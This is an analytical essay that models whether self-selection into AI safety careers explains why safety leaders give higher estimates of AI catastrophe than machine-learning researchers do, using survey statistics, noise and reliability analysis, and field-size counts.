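In the third model, the chance of entering rises smoothly with a person's estimate, with no cut-off. The simplest version makes the chance proportional to exp(bL), where L is the person's log-odds and b measures how strongly the estimate matters. exp(bL) is the odds raised to the power b, so if b is 0, the estimate makes no difference, and if b is 1, a person with twice the odds is twice as likely to enter.

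With a bell curve for the pool, this rule has an exact solution. Call the middle of the curve m and its spread s. The share of the pool with log-odds near L is proportional to

exp(−(L − m)² / 2s²)

To get the entrants with log-odds near L, we multiply this by the chance of entering, exp(bL). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the entrants are distributed in proportion to

exp(bL − (L − m)² / 2s²)

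If we put everything over 2s² and collect the terms that contain L, the exponent becomes −(L² − 2L(m + bs²)) / 2s², plus terms without L, which only affect the total number of entrants. Completing the square gives

exp(−(L − (m + bs²))² / 2s²)

This is another bell curve, still with spread s but centred on m + bs². Graded entry therefore shifts the whole curve up without changing its shape, and the gap is bs².

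For a gap of 1.10 and a spread of 1.7, b has to be 1.10/2.89, or 0.38. This is weak sorting, since each doubling of the odds a person gives catastrophe raises their chance of entering by 30%. The odds at 25% are 6.33 times the odds at 5%, and 6.33 to the power 0.38 is 2.02. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% therefore needs to be only about twice as likely to go into safety research as a person who puts it at 5%.

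It may help to see this with people in it. Suppose the pool has 10,000 researchers and 100 of them become safety researchers:

| Catastrophe estimate | Researchers in the pool | Safety researchers | Chance of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 3,300 | 14 | roughly 1 in 240 |
| 5% to 25% | 4,110 | 36 | roughly 1 in 110 |
| 25% to 50% | 1,610 | 24 | roughly 1 in 70 |
| Above 50% | 980 | 26 | roughly 1 in 40 |

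Half of the safety researchers have estimates above 25%, as at the summit. Yet of the 980 people who think catastrophe is more likely than not, 954 work outside safety research, so a person's estimate is a poor guide to whether they will enter the field. Selection raises the median only because estimates in the pool differ so widely. A person at 90% is about 13 times as likely to enter as a person at 1%, and the pool has people near both extremes.

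The derivation works only if the chance of entering is small, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and exp(bL) has no upper limit. At an entry rate of 1%, a person with an estimate of 99% would have about an 11% chance of entering. The formula would start to fail at an entry rate near 10%, and then only for people who are almost certain of catastrophe.

### How far the result depends on the curve

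The "twice as likely" result relies on a curve that we know to be wrong in its lower half, so it needs a test. The simplest test uses only the reported shares. Out of every 100 researchers, 26 gave at least 25% and 74 gave less. For the 26 to supply half of the entrants, they must on average be 74/26, or 2.85, times as likely to enter as the other 74. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the rule for entry. The ratio is larger than 2 because it compares two whole groups, one of which includes people at 70% and 90% and the other people at 0%.

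For a second test, we keep the upper half of the 2024 curve, with its spread of 1.7, and stretch the lower half to a spread of about 3.6, which puts its lower quartile at 1%, as in the survey. If we apply graded entry to this lopsided curve, a field median of 25% requires b to be about 0.32, and a person at 25% is 1.8 times as likely to enter as one at 5%. The extra people at the bottom make the sorting slightly easier because they are very unlikely to enter, which raises the field's median.

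The stress case has a gap of 1.85. With the 2023 spread of 2.3, b is 1.85/5.29, or 0.35, and a person at 25% has to be 1.9 times as likely to enter as a person at 5%. This much larger gap requires slightly weaker sorting because the 2023 answers are more spread out, and for a given b the gap grows with the square of the spread. The alternative 2023 curve, with a median of 8.8% and a spread of 1.94, has a gap of 1.24 and gives almost the same answer, with b at 0.33 and a ratio of 1.8.

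Combining the low 2023 median with the narrow 2024 spread requires stronger selection than the main case. Here b must be 0.64, so a person whose estimate is 25% has to be 3.3 times as likely to enter the field as one whose estimate is 5%. That is still far from a rule that only believers get in. The result depends heavily on the spread, and part of the spread in the surveys is response noise, which would not affect anyone's career.

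### What b includes

Anything that makes people with higher estimates more likely to end up in the field contributes to b, not just how much they care about their estimates. They may be more motivated, but they may also be more likely to have friends there, live in a city with safety organisations, or impress an interviewer who shares their view. Aptitude and luck contribute only if they are correlated with high estimates. Otherwise, they affect only the total number who enter.

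Career choice was only the first filter the summit guests passed through. If the chance of passing each filter is proportional to a power of a person's odds, the powers add up, because exp(b₁L) times exp(b₂L) is exp((b₁ + b₂)L). A total of 0.38 could therefore consist of 0.19 from career choice and 0.19 from everything after it. A person at 25% would then be only 1.4 times as likely as a person at 5% to take up safety work, and 1.4 times as likely to get from there to the summit. We don't know how the total divides, but if promotions or invitations favoured worried people at all, career choice accounts for less of it.

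### The models against the summit answers

| | Median | Quartiles | Mean | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 | 25% | 14% and 50% | 34% | 5% |
| Sharp threshold, 5% enter | 76% | 70% and 83% | 77% | 65% |
| Threshold plus chance, floor of 10% | 26% | 16% and 44% | 32% | 10% |
| Graded entry, b = 0.38 | 25% | 10% and 51% | 32% | none |

Strict sorting on the estimate would produce a far larger gap than the surveys show, and requiring people to believe in at least a 1% risk would produce a much smaller one. The graded model, in which worried people are only mildly more likely to enter safety research, produces the observed gap. It is therefore not enough for a sceptic of the selection argument to point out that the field is open to people with low estimates, or that plenty of very worried people never join it. Both are true in the graded model, where selection still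 accounts for the whole gap.

The graded model fits poorly at the low end. It predicts that 14% of safety researchers would give estimates below 5%, or about eight of the 59 guests who published their answers, but none did. If the answers were independent, the chance of that would be well below 1%. Guests rounding 4% up to 5% would explain only a little of the mismatch. The summit guests' answers also varied less than the model predicts, with a spread of about 1.35 instead of 1.7.

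Combining the two milder models removes most of this difference. Suppose nobody below 5% enters, and above 5% the chance of entering rises as in graded entry. The median is 25% when b is 0.23, which makes a person at 25% about 1.5 times as likely to enter as a person at 5%. The quartiles are 12% and 48%, and the mean is 32%. These figures are closer to the summit's than those from graded entry alone. A floor at 5% is also more plausible than one at 10%, since people who think a danger is remote seldom make a career of it. But the combined model has two adjustable numbers, and the summit provides only a handful of summary figures from 59 people, so a close match is unsurprising and only weak evidence that people really enter the field this way.

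## How much disagreement the models need

In the models so far, the pool's whole spread, 1.7 in log-odds, represents real differences in belief. But a survey answer is not quite the same as the belief behind a career choice. Someone who answered 30% in a gloomy mood, and would have answered 8% a week later, did not change jobs because of the 30%. If much of the spread comes from answers like that, there is less real disagreement for selection to act on, so selection must be stricter to produce the same gap.

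### The least a sharp threshold needs

The sharp threshold produced a gap four times too large at an entry rate of 1%. In a pool that disagreed less, it would produce the right one. At that entry rate the entrants' median lies 2.576 spreads above the pool's median, so a gap of 1.10 needs a spread of 1.10/2.576, or 0.43. The same division gives the other values:

| Entry rate | Spread needed for a gap of 1.10 | Share of the observed variance | Entrants' quartiles | Spread needed for a gap of 1.85 |
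|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10/2.576 = 0.43 | 6% | 24% and 27% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 1.10/1.960 = 0.56 | 11% | 23% and 28% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 1.10/1.645 = 0.67 | 15% | 23% and 29% | 1.12 |

A spread of 0.43 is very little disagreement. In such a pool, 95% of researchers would put the probability of catastrophe between about 5% and 20%, but at least half of the real answers fall outside that range. Researchers therefore disagree enough for selection to produce the gap, and any doubt that it could has to rest on something else.

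The third column shows how strict sorting could still explain the gap. Variance is the square of the spread, and 0.43² is about 6% of 1.7². A sharp threshold at an entry rate of 1% would therefore reproduce the gap if only about 6% of the variance in the answers came from beliefs that people act on. Whether selection has to be mild or could be very strict depends on what makes up the observed spread.

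### Settled belief and response noise

Suppose a survey has four respondents. If they thought the question over on many different days, two would come out at around 4% and the other two at around 23%. On the day of the survey, one person in each pair feels cheerful and the other has just read some bad news. The cheerful ones answer 1.5% and 10%, and the gloomy ones 10% and 45%. These answers are more spread out than the four people's considered views, and the two who answer 10% have considered views of around 4% and 23%.

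In log-odds, the settled beliefs are −3.2 and −1.2, one unit either side of −2.2, so their variance is 1. The answers are −4.2, −2.2, −2.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 2. Response noise is the part of an answer that would change if the same person were asked again. The survey's reliability is the share of the variance in answers that remains without this noise, which here is 1/2. If the noise is independent each time, researchers can measure reliability by asking people the same question twice and correlating their answers.

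In the graded model, the gap equals b (how strongly the estimate affects entry) times the variance in estimates. Only variance in settled beliefs counts, because only settled beliefs can influence a person's career. Noise does not add to the gap, because it pushes answers down as often as up. If the survey's reliability is R, the settled part of the variance is 2.89R, so b must be 1.10/(2.89R) to produce the gap of 1.10. The table converts b into the advantage that a person with a settled estimate of 25% needs over a person at 5%. The last column gives the range that would contain about two-thirds of the answers from a person with a settled estimate of 10% who took the survey many times.

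| Reliability | Settled spread | b | Advantage of 25% over 5% | Answers from a person at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.38 | 2.0 times | always 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 2.4 times | 5% to 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 4.1 times | 3% to 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 10 times | 3% to 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.90 | 33 times | 2% to 34% |

The required advantage grows slowly at first and then very fast as reliability falls. If 1% of the pool enters and reliability is 0.5, about 1 in 270 people at 5% become safety researchers, compared with 1 in 66 people at 25%. At a reliability of 0.2, the figures are 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 35. Sorting is no longer mild at 0.2, although one person's answers would look much the same at either reliability.

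The stress case, which has a gap of 1.85 and a spread of 2.3, behaves similarly. It requires advantages of 1.9, 3.6 and 25 times at reliabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Noise also makes the threshold-plus-chance model more demanding. To give a median of 25%, the floor on settled estimates has to rise from 9% at full reliability to 15% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.2. With a floor of 20%, somebody who settled on a one-in-six chance of human extinction would never consider the field.

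### What the surveys show about reliability

The obvious test is to ask the same machine-learning researchers for a catastrophe estimate twice, a few months apart, and correlate the answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The available evidence is indirect, and the most familiar part of it doesn't help.

That part is the steadiness of the AI Impacts median across wordings and years. A group's median can be steady even if its members' answers are not. If every answer were half noise, the errors of hundreds of respondents would cancel, and a fresh sample would have the same median and spread as the last one. We would therefore see near-identical distributions in 2022 and 2023 whether individual answers were reliable or not. AI Impacts lists as a limitation that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", meaning that they change with the framing of the question.

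The 2023 median differed by 0.75 between two wordings, which is large compared with the gap but small compared with the spread. If each person were equally likely to have either wording in mind, this difference would add 0.14 to the variance, about 5% of the total of 2.89.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive show the same thing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and their median answer was 20 years. Others estimated the probability of this happening within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. The two forms of the question therefore differ by 0.85 in log-odds for the 20-year date. But the middle 70% of the probabilities ran from 4% to 75%, which implies a standard deviation of about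 2.1 in log-odds, so a shift of 0.85 accounts for only about 4% of the variance.

Because each person saw only one version, these comparisons detect only shifts that most people share. If one wording raised some people's answers and lowered others' by as much, the medians would match and the comparisons would not detect the noise.

Grace and colleagues cite, as an extreme example, a study of college graduates that found a much larger effect. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". A factor of a million is 13.8 in log-odds. If machine-learning researchers were that malleable, neither the spread nor the gap would mean anything. AI Impacts replies that the effect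 has appeared only once, and that someone who means one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If learning about other rare risks lowered people's estimates, theirs should be far lower. These replies are reasonable, but they address whether the typical answer is too high, and answers can be noisy even if the typical one is not too high.

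Rounding is also a minor source of noise. If people's estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 10% and they report the nearer of the two, the variance of the rounding error is 0.75²/12, or 0.05, where 0.75 is the gap in log-odds. Between 1% and 5%, where the gap is much wider, the variance is 0.23, which is 8% of the observed variance. Rounding adds no response noise for someone who would round the same way every time.

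### One group, two questions

Grace and colleagues explain that each respondent to the 2023 survey answered one of the three extinction questions and also the five-outcome question, so in one sense the survey asked the same people twice. The median was 5% for both the worst of the five outcomes and the general extinction question, but the mean was 9% for the worst outcome and 16.2% for extinction. Only one respondent in ten gave the worst outcome 25% or more, whereas the curve fitted earlier puts about a fifth of respondents at or above 25% on the extinction question. Unless the curve is badly wrong, around half of the people who gave at least 25% when asked directly about extinction must have given the worst outcome less than 25% in the five-outcome question, although that outcome is at least as broad.

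A bell curve with a median of 5% and a 90th percentile of 25% has a spread of 1.44 and a mean of 9.7%, a little above the survey's 9.0%. The spread on the direct question was 2.3. If a person's settled belief enters both answers in full, the spread of settled beliefs is at most 1.44, the smaller of the two, and the reliability of the direct question is at most (1.44/2.3)², or 0.39. In the stress case, a settled spread of 1.44 raises the required advantage from 1.9 times to about 5 times.

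That limit depends on how people handle the five boxes. Someone who thinks extinction 60% likely may still want to put something in every box, and so write 35%. If everybody's high estimate shrinks in this way, the same people remain the most worried on both questions, and reliability could be close to 1. The correlation between each person's two answers would help to settle this, and it can be calculated from the anonymised responses that Grace and colleagues have put online. A low correlation would count against the graded model more than a high one would support it, because people who answer two similar questions within a quarter of an hour try to be consistent.

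### Asking the same people again

The best-known repeat survey of machine-learning researchers is *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). In 2019, the team contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and could match the forecasts of 49. This group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from two separate large samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant in so small a group. Individual researchers may have changed their forecasts while the overall view stayed stable, but the small sample and events between the surveys could also explain these results.

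In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues also used the five-outcome question, and the median for "extremely bad" among 373 people was 2%, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The difference is 0.95 in log-odds, almost as large as the gap between the professions, even though authors at the same two conferences were answering nearly the same question. This is a reason for caution about the medians. Some of the 373 had also taken part in 2016, so the data may already contain a small retest of something close to a catastrophe estimate.

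*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides a retest of the estimate itself. It matched the answers of 89 people who chose one of seven probability bands before the event and again after it. In between, they heard a 13-minute talk by Soares arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the floor. Even so, 61% chose the same band both times.

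In the audience, 61% chose the same band twice, far more than a noisy survey would produce. If the audience's estimates were as spread out as the researchers' and each answer contained fresh noise, a reliability of 0.5 would put only about a quarter of people in the same band twice. Under the same assumptions, reaching 61% requires a reliability of about 0.95. But the two answers were only an hour apart, and most people can remember which of seven boxes they ticked, so 0.95 is best read as an upper limit.

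Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Among the 15 people with little previous exposure to the subject, nine went up and none went down. Noise would have moved some of them in each direction, so this looks like persuasion, but it does show that newcomers change their estimates easily. Among the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same band and two moved down. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if estimates become more stable as people think about them. In that case, safety researchers' answers should contain less noise than those of the pool.

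### People without an estimate

One contributor to an online discussion of these surveys argued that most machine-learning researchers have no state of mind that a probability of catastrophe would describe, which is a stronger claim than that their answers are noisy. In this view, they distrust long abstract arguments and so don't consider extinction as a possible outcome, and the number they give a survey doesn't really reflect a view of their own. This fits an observation in the essay under discussion that about half of the researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, but few acted in public as if they thought their work had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster. The essay itself gave other explanations, including a reluctance to be the first to sound alarmed, and people often believe in a danger and carry on as before.

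Some evidence suggests that many respondents are improvising. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. The lowest answer, "very little", came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose it still gave a number.

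Noise concentrated in people with no settled estimate weakens the selection argument less than noise spread evenly over everybody. Suppose half of the pool reports a settled estimate, while the other half has none and gives whatever answer seems reasonable. If the two halves' answers are distributed alike, reliability across the pool is 0.5. But people who have never formed a view about AI catastrophe seldom go into AI safety. If none of them do, all the entrants come from the half with settled estimates, where the spread is still 1.7, and the required advantage falls back from 4 times to 2. The truth is presumably between these two cases, with some people improvising entirely and the rest a little unsure of their own number.

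### The spread among safety leaders

The safety leaders' answers provide a second test, because each kind of sorting predicts how much they should disagree. Sharp sorting on a settled spread of 0.43 would leave them almost unanimous. At a 1% entry rate, their quartiles would be 24% and 27%, and the standard deviation would be under 3 percentage points. At the February 2026 summit, the quartiles were 14% and 50%, and the standard deviation was 24.2 points.

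Noise in the safety leaders' answers could make up the difference, but only if it supplied about 99% of the variance. A guest who answered 14% and a guest who answered 50% would then hold practically the same view, close to 25%, and could easily have given each other's answers a week later. That is hard to believe of people who work on the problem. The summit data are also slight evidence against it. Guests who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, and the correlation between the expected date and the risk estimate was −0.25. If settled belief made up only 1% of the variance in the risk answers, and the noise in the two answers were unrelated, the correlation could not exceed 0.1 in size. This evidence is weaker than the argument from the guests' profession, because a correlation of 0.25 among 59 people would turn up by chance about 6% of the time if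 the true value were zero.

Graded entry does much better, with predicted quartiles of 10% and 51%. Under it, settled belief has the same spread among the entrants as in the pool. The summit answers have a spread of about 1.35, so the spread of settled belief cannot exceed that in either group. Reliability in the pool is therefore at most (1.35/1.7)², or 0.63, and the required advantage is at least threefold. If reliability in the pool is 0.5, the guests' noise has a spread of about 0.6, half that of the machine-learning researchers, which is believable for people who have had years to think about their answer. If it is 0.2, noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance even among the guests.

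However, this limit is loose because it rests on only 59 answers. The standard error of the summit spread is about 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.95 to 1.75. A spread of 0.95 would limit reliability to about 0.3, while a spread of 1.75 would set no limit.

The sample is also too small for the quartiles to distinguish graded entry from threshold plus chance. The ranges below show where 95% of samples of 59 people would fall if each model were exactly right and the answers contained no noise.

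| | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Graded entry, b = 0.38 | 10% (6% to 16%) | 51% (37% to 65%) |
| Threshold plus chance, floor of 10% | 16% (13% to 20%) | 44% (33% to 55%) |
| Summit, February 2026 | 14% | 50% |

The summit's quartiles lie inside all four ranges, so they don't rule out either model. With four times as many respondents, the ranges for the lower quartile would be 7% to 12% under graded entry and 14% to 18% under the floor, and would no longer overlap. The lowest answers are more informative, and they fit neither model in its pure form. Adding noise improves the floor model's fit, because somebody with a settled estimate of 12% may well answer 5% on the day. Graded entry still predicts too many answers below 5%, however its total spread of 1.7 is divided between belief and noise.

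### Plausible noise levels

Reliabilities between about 0.4 and 0.8 seem the most plausible, though this is a judgement, because none of the evidence measures reliability directly. For reliability to be near 1, machine-learning researchers, most of whom have no particular interest in the subject, would have to hold their estimates as firmly as the Harvard audience did over a single hour. For it to be 0.2 or less, most of the disagreement among safety leaders would have to be noise, and no known effect of rounding or wording is nearly large enough to produce that much. Only the comparison with the five-outcome question suggests a value as low as 0.39, and the question's format can explain that result.

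Over that range, a person with a settled estimate of 25% has to be between 2.4 and 6 times as likely to end up among the safety leaders as a person with a settled estimate of 5%. This is stricter than the factor of 2 that the raw answers suggested, but if many of the noisy answers come from people with no view, the true requirement is closer to 2.4. A sharp threshold at a 1% entry rate needs a reliability of 0.06, which is far outside the range of reliabilities considered here.

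## What entry rates the models need

Under a sharp threshold, the size of the safety field matters a great deal, because a smaller field contains only the most worried people. Under graded entry, the size drops out of the formula. Real careers probably fall between the two, because they depend partly on belief and partly on talent, luck and visas. To work out how strongly belief must influence entry to explain the gap, we need to know roughly what share of the pool enters the field.

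### Counting safety researchers

The most detailed recent count appeared on an online forum in 2025. Its compiler listed 70 technical safety organisations and 45 that work on governance, policy or advocacy, and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents. The total was about 1,100 people, 600 of them technical. The same compiler's figure for 2022 was 400.

Readers found that the list both missed people and included some it shouldn't have. It counted 10 people at a Berkeley centre, but a researcher there thought the true number was about 18. The same researcher pointed out that the list left out several Chinese groups and everyone who works on safety at an organisation that doesn't call itself a safety organisation. Someone at a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

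Other estimates are rougher. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She draws on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. For those companies, her remark agrees with the 2025 list, which has 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

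The 2025 total is probably too low now. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships this year. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work on AI safety. At that rate, this year's fellowships would add 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than the whole field in 2025. The review's author doubts that every programme does as well, and some fellows presumably attend more than one. A total of 3,000 safety researchers is therefore a generous upper estimate.

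Counts based on published papers give much larger numbers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 1,282 papers accepted at AI conferences in 2025 as safety research, or 6.4% of the total, compared with 34 papers, or 0.5%, in 2020. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds 20,690 authors of papers on AI safety or AI ethics, and 44.6% of the papers are purely about safety. If the same share of authors published on safety, that would be about 9,200 people. But someone with a single paper on safety doesn't necessarily work mainly on reducing severe risks, so this counts a different and wider group.

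The measured gap also has a small flaw, because the AI Impacts sample must include some safety researchers. AI Impacts surveys authors from mainstream venues, and *Whose Safety?* reports that 97.1% of safety papers appear at those venues and not at the specialist ethics conferences. If safety researchers made up 6.4% of the respondents and had the same estimates as the summit guests, the other respondents' estimates would be about 0.08 lower in log-odds than the full sample's, and the gap would be 1.17 instead of 1.10.

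### Counting the pool

The number of machine-learning researchers depends on who counts as one. The narrowest pool is the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 101,120 attendees at 16 selected AI conferences in 2025. That figure includes online participants and counts people once for each conference they attended. The report also gives 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, and the 21 countries it lists, which don't include China, add up to about 523,000. The widest pool is the more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals tracked in *Talent in, talent out*, a study by the European think tank interface, which also excludes China's domestic workforce.

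| Pool | Size | Entry rate with 1,100 safety researchers | Entry rate with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2023 invitees | 20,000 | 5.5% | 15% |
| Conference attendances, 2025 | 101,000 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Leading authors and inventors, 21 countries | 523,000 | 0.21% | 0.57% |
| Technical AI professionals | 1,600,000 | 0.07% | 0.19% |

The two middle rows are the most sensible comparison. The first pool covers only one year's authors at a few venues, while safety researchers have entered the field over many years. The last pool includes many engineers who have never done research. An entry rate between 0.2% and 3%, a fifteenfold range, therefore seems reasonable.

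### Belief as one influence among many

The answer hardly depends on where in that range the true rate lies. To see why, suppose each person in the pool has a propensity to enter safety research, a single score that combines everything relevant, including their estimate, aptitude, friends, savings and willingness to move. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Everyone with a score above a cut-off z enters, and z is set so that a share r of the pool scores above it.

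The correlation between people's estimates and their propensity, written ρ, measures how much belief matters. If ρ is 1, the estimate alone decides, and we are back at the sharp threshold. If ρ is 0, the estimate has no influence. The gap is

gap = ρ × s × φ(z)/r

Here s is the spread of estimates in the pool, and φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off z. The average propensity of the people who enter is φ(z)/r. To calculate it, we integrate yφ(y) from z upwards and divide by r, the share of people who enter. The integral equals φ(z) because the slope of φ at y is −yφ(y).

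At an entry rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and φ(z) is 0.0267, so the average entrant is 2.67 standard deviations above the pool in propensity. Their estimates are above the pool's average by only a fraction ρ of that, and multiplying by s converts the result into log-odds. With s at 1.7, a gap of 1.10 needs a ρ of 1.10/(1.7 × 2.67), or 0.24. (Strictly, the formula gives the difference in mean log-odds. With a correlation this weak, the entrants' curve stays almost symmetrical, so the median moves by practically the same amount.)

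| Entry rate | Cut-off z | φ(z)/r | Correlation needed | With reliability of 0.5 | Stress case (gap 1.85, spread 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Making the field a hundred times smaller only halves the required correlation. The bell curve thins out so fast that most entrants are just above the cut-off, wherever it is. Cutting the entry rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises their average propensity by only 0.7 standard deviations. Across the entry rates in the previous table, from 0.07% to 15%, the required correlation ranges from 0.19 to 0.42.

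The correlation is also consistent with the graded model. At each of the three entry rates above, someone whose estimate is 25% is 2.1 to 2.2 times as likely to enter as someone whose estimate is 5%, close to the earlier factor of 2. A smaller field needs a lower correlation because the same twofold advantage has less effect on who enters when nearly everyone stays out.

A correlation of 0.24 is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so about 6% of the variation in propensity is associated with people's estimates. The correlation between the summit guests' risk estimates and their expected dates for human-level AI was about the same size, and the organisers called it weak and noisy.

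### People who were never machine-learning researchers

So far, the models have treated safety researchers as former machine-learning researchers, which is wrong for much of the field. Of the 1,134 people in the 2025 list's two tables, 489 (43%) are at organisations in the governance, policy and advocacy table. Some of them may once have written machine-learning papers, but most policy analysts and campaigners presumably never did, so AI Impacts would not have surveyed them.

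Published figures on what safety researchers did before entering the field are scarce, but the hiring review describes the usual routes. Many technical researchers join young through university safety groups, whose organisers mostly study computer science or a related subject, and then through fellowships. Others, including the review's author, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and pursue jobs in it. The review assumes that almost everyone in the community wants to dedicate their career to reducing risk.

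A student who joins a safety group in the second year of a degree has not left another profession. They chose safety when they noticed the question, thought it important and started going to meetings. Selection could still explain the student's high estimate, but the pool would be different, perhaps all the students at that university, and nobody has surveyed those students to find their median estimate.

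Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the safety researchers come from a community with a median estimate of 40% and half come from machine learning, and that both groups have a spread of 1.7. For the whole field to have a median of 25%, the half from machine learning needs a median of only 14%. The odds are 2 to 3 in the community, 1 to 3 in the whole field, and 1 to 6 among the former machine-learning researchers. To raise the median from the profession's 10% to 14%, people with an estimate of 25% need to be only 1.3 times as likely to enter as people with an estimate of 5%.

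The machine-learning half of the field now needs very little selection, but only because the example started with a community whose median estimate was 40%. Anyone explaining the gap by selection also has to explain how the community reached that median. Its members may have been worried before they joined, or they may have joined for other reasons and become worried because of the community. We can't tell which from the entry rate.

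A wider pool lowers the correlation that selection needs. If the field drew on 11 million people, 1,100 entrants would be 0.01% of them, and the required correlation would fall to 0.16, provided these people's estimates had the same median and spread as the machine-learning researchers'. This assumption may fail, because most people outside the profession may never have considered an AI catastrophe. If so, they have no estimate for selection to act on, and entry depends first on whether they hear about the subject.

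### A chain of filters

Entry is therefore better treated as several steps. A person hears about the risk and pays attention, joins a community that discusses it, takes a job in the field, becomes prominent and receives an invitation to the summit. If a higher estimate makes each step a little more likely, the advantages multiply. For example, if someone with a 25% estimate is 1.15 times as likely to complete each of the five steps as someone with a 5% estimate, they are 1.15^5, or about 2.01, times as likely to complete all five.

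Suppose 100,000 people put the risk at 5% and another 100,000 put it at 25%. The pass rates below are invented, and only the ratio between them matters. The last column shows the median estimate among those who remain after the same filters are applied to the whole pool, which has a median of 10%.

| Filter | Pass rate at 5% | Pass rate at 25% | Left at 5% | Left at 25% | Median of all who remain |
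|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 40% | 46% | 40,000 | 46,000 | 12% |
| Community | 10% | 11.5% | 4,000 | 5,290 | 15% |
| Career | 10% | 11.5% | 400 | 608 | 18% |
| Leadership | 10% | 11.5% | 40 | 70 | 21% |
| Invitation | 50% | 57.5% | 20 | 40 | 25% |

No single step in this chain looks like selection on belief. At the career stage, 10% of one group and 11.5% of the other take jobs in the field, and an observer would need to follow thousands of people to be sure the rates differed. Yet the guests at the end of the chain have the same median estimate as the summit's.

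The filters would have to be stronger if the survey answers are partly noise. For reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.4, the total advantage would have to be 2.4 to 6 times, or about 1.2 to 1.4 at each of five steps. One step could also work the other way, for example if organisations preferred calm people as leaders. Without noise, if that step favoured the person with the 5% estimate by 1.15 to 1, the other four would each need a ratio of 1.23.

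Some evidence supports several of the steps. At the attention stage, the audience that chose to attend the Harvard event already had high estimates when it arrived. At the career stage, employers look for people who share their aims. In the hiring review, a grantmaker says that organisations usually have to choose between someone inexperienced who shares their values and someone experienced from outside the community, and that the first is usually the better choice. People who share those aims presumably tend to give higher estimates, though someone who puts the risk at 5% can also be thoroughly committed to preventing extinction.

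Chance also plays a large part at this stage. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some receive thousands of applications, so reviewers can spend very little time on each. The review's author thinks many promising candidates drop out for quite random reasons. Random rejection doesn't undo selection that has already happened, but it means a very low acceptance rate isn't evidence of strict selection on belief.

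The evidence is thinnest for leadership. The chain predicts that ordinary safety researchers have a lower median than the summit guests, about 18% against 25%, because they have passed two fewer filters. The 2021 medians for working safety researchers were 10% and (on Bensinger's first question) 20%, on either side of 18%. They are a poor test, though, because the median machine-learning researcher's estimate was 5% then and the wording differed. Asking junior staff the summit question today would be a much better test.

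### The dispute over the guest list

The invitation is the only filter that people have argued about in detail. *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the organisers' announcement of an earlier edition, describes an event for professionals who work directly or indirectly towards existential security, meaning a low risk of such catastrophes.

One commenter complained that the organisers had picked guests because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, and guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also objected to presenting the results as the opinion of the field's leaders.

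An organiser accepted the point about selection as fair for an event focused on existential risk, but said the guests held a wide range of views. Another commenter thought this missed the objection, because several groups outside that cluster also worry about existential risk, such as the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and a group around Anthropic. A guest replied that about two and a half of these five had been decently represented. The commenter proposed a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited the few sharpest critics of the consensus in each group, and expected the summit to get a middling score.

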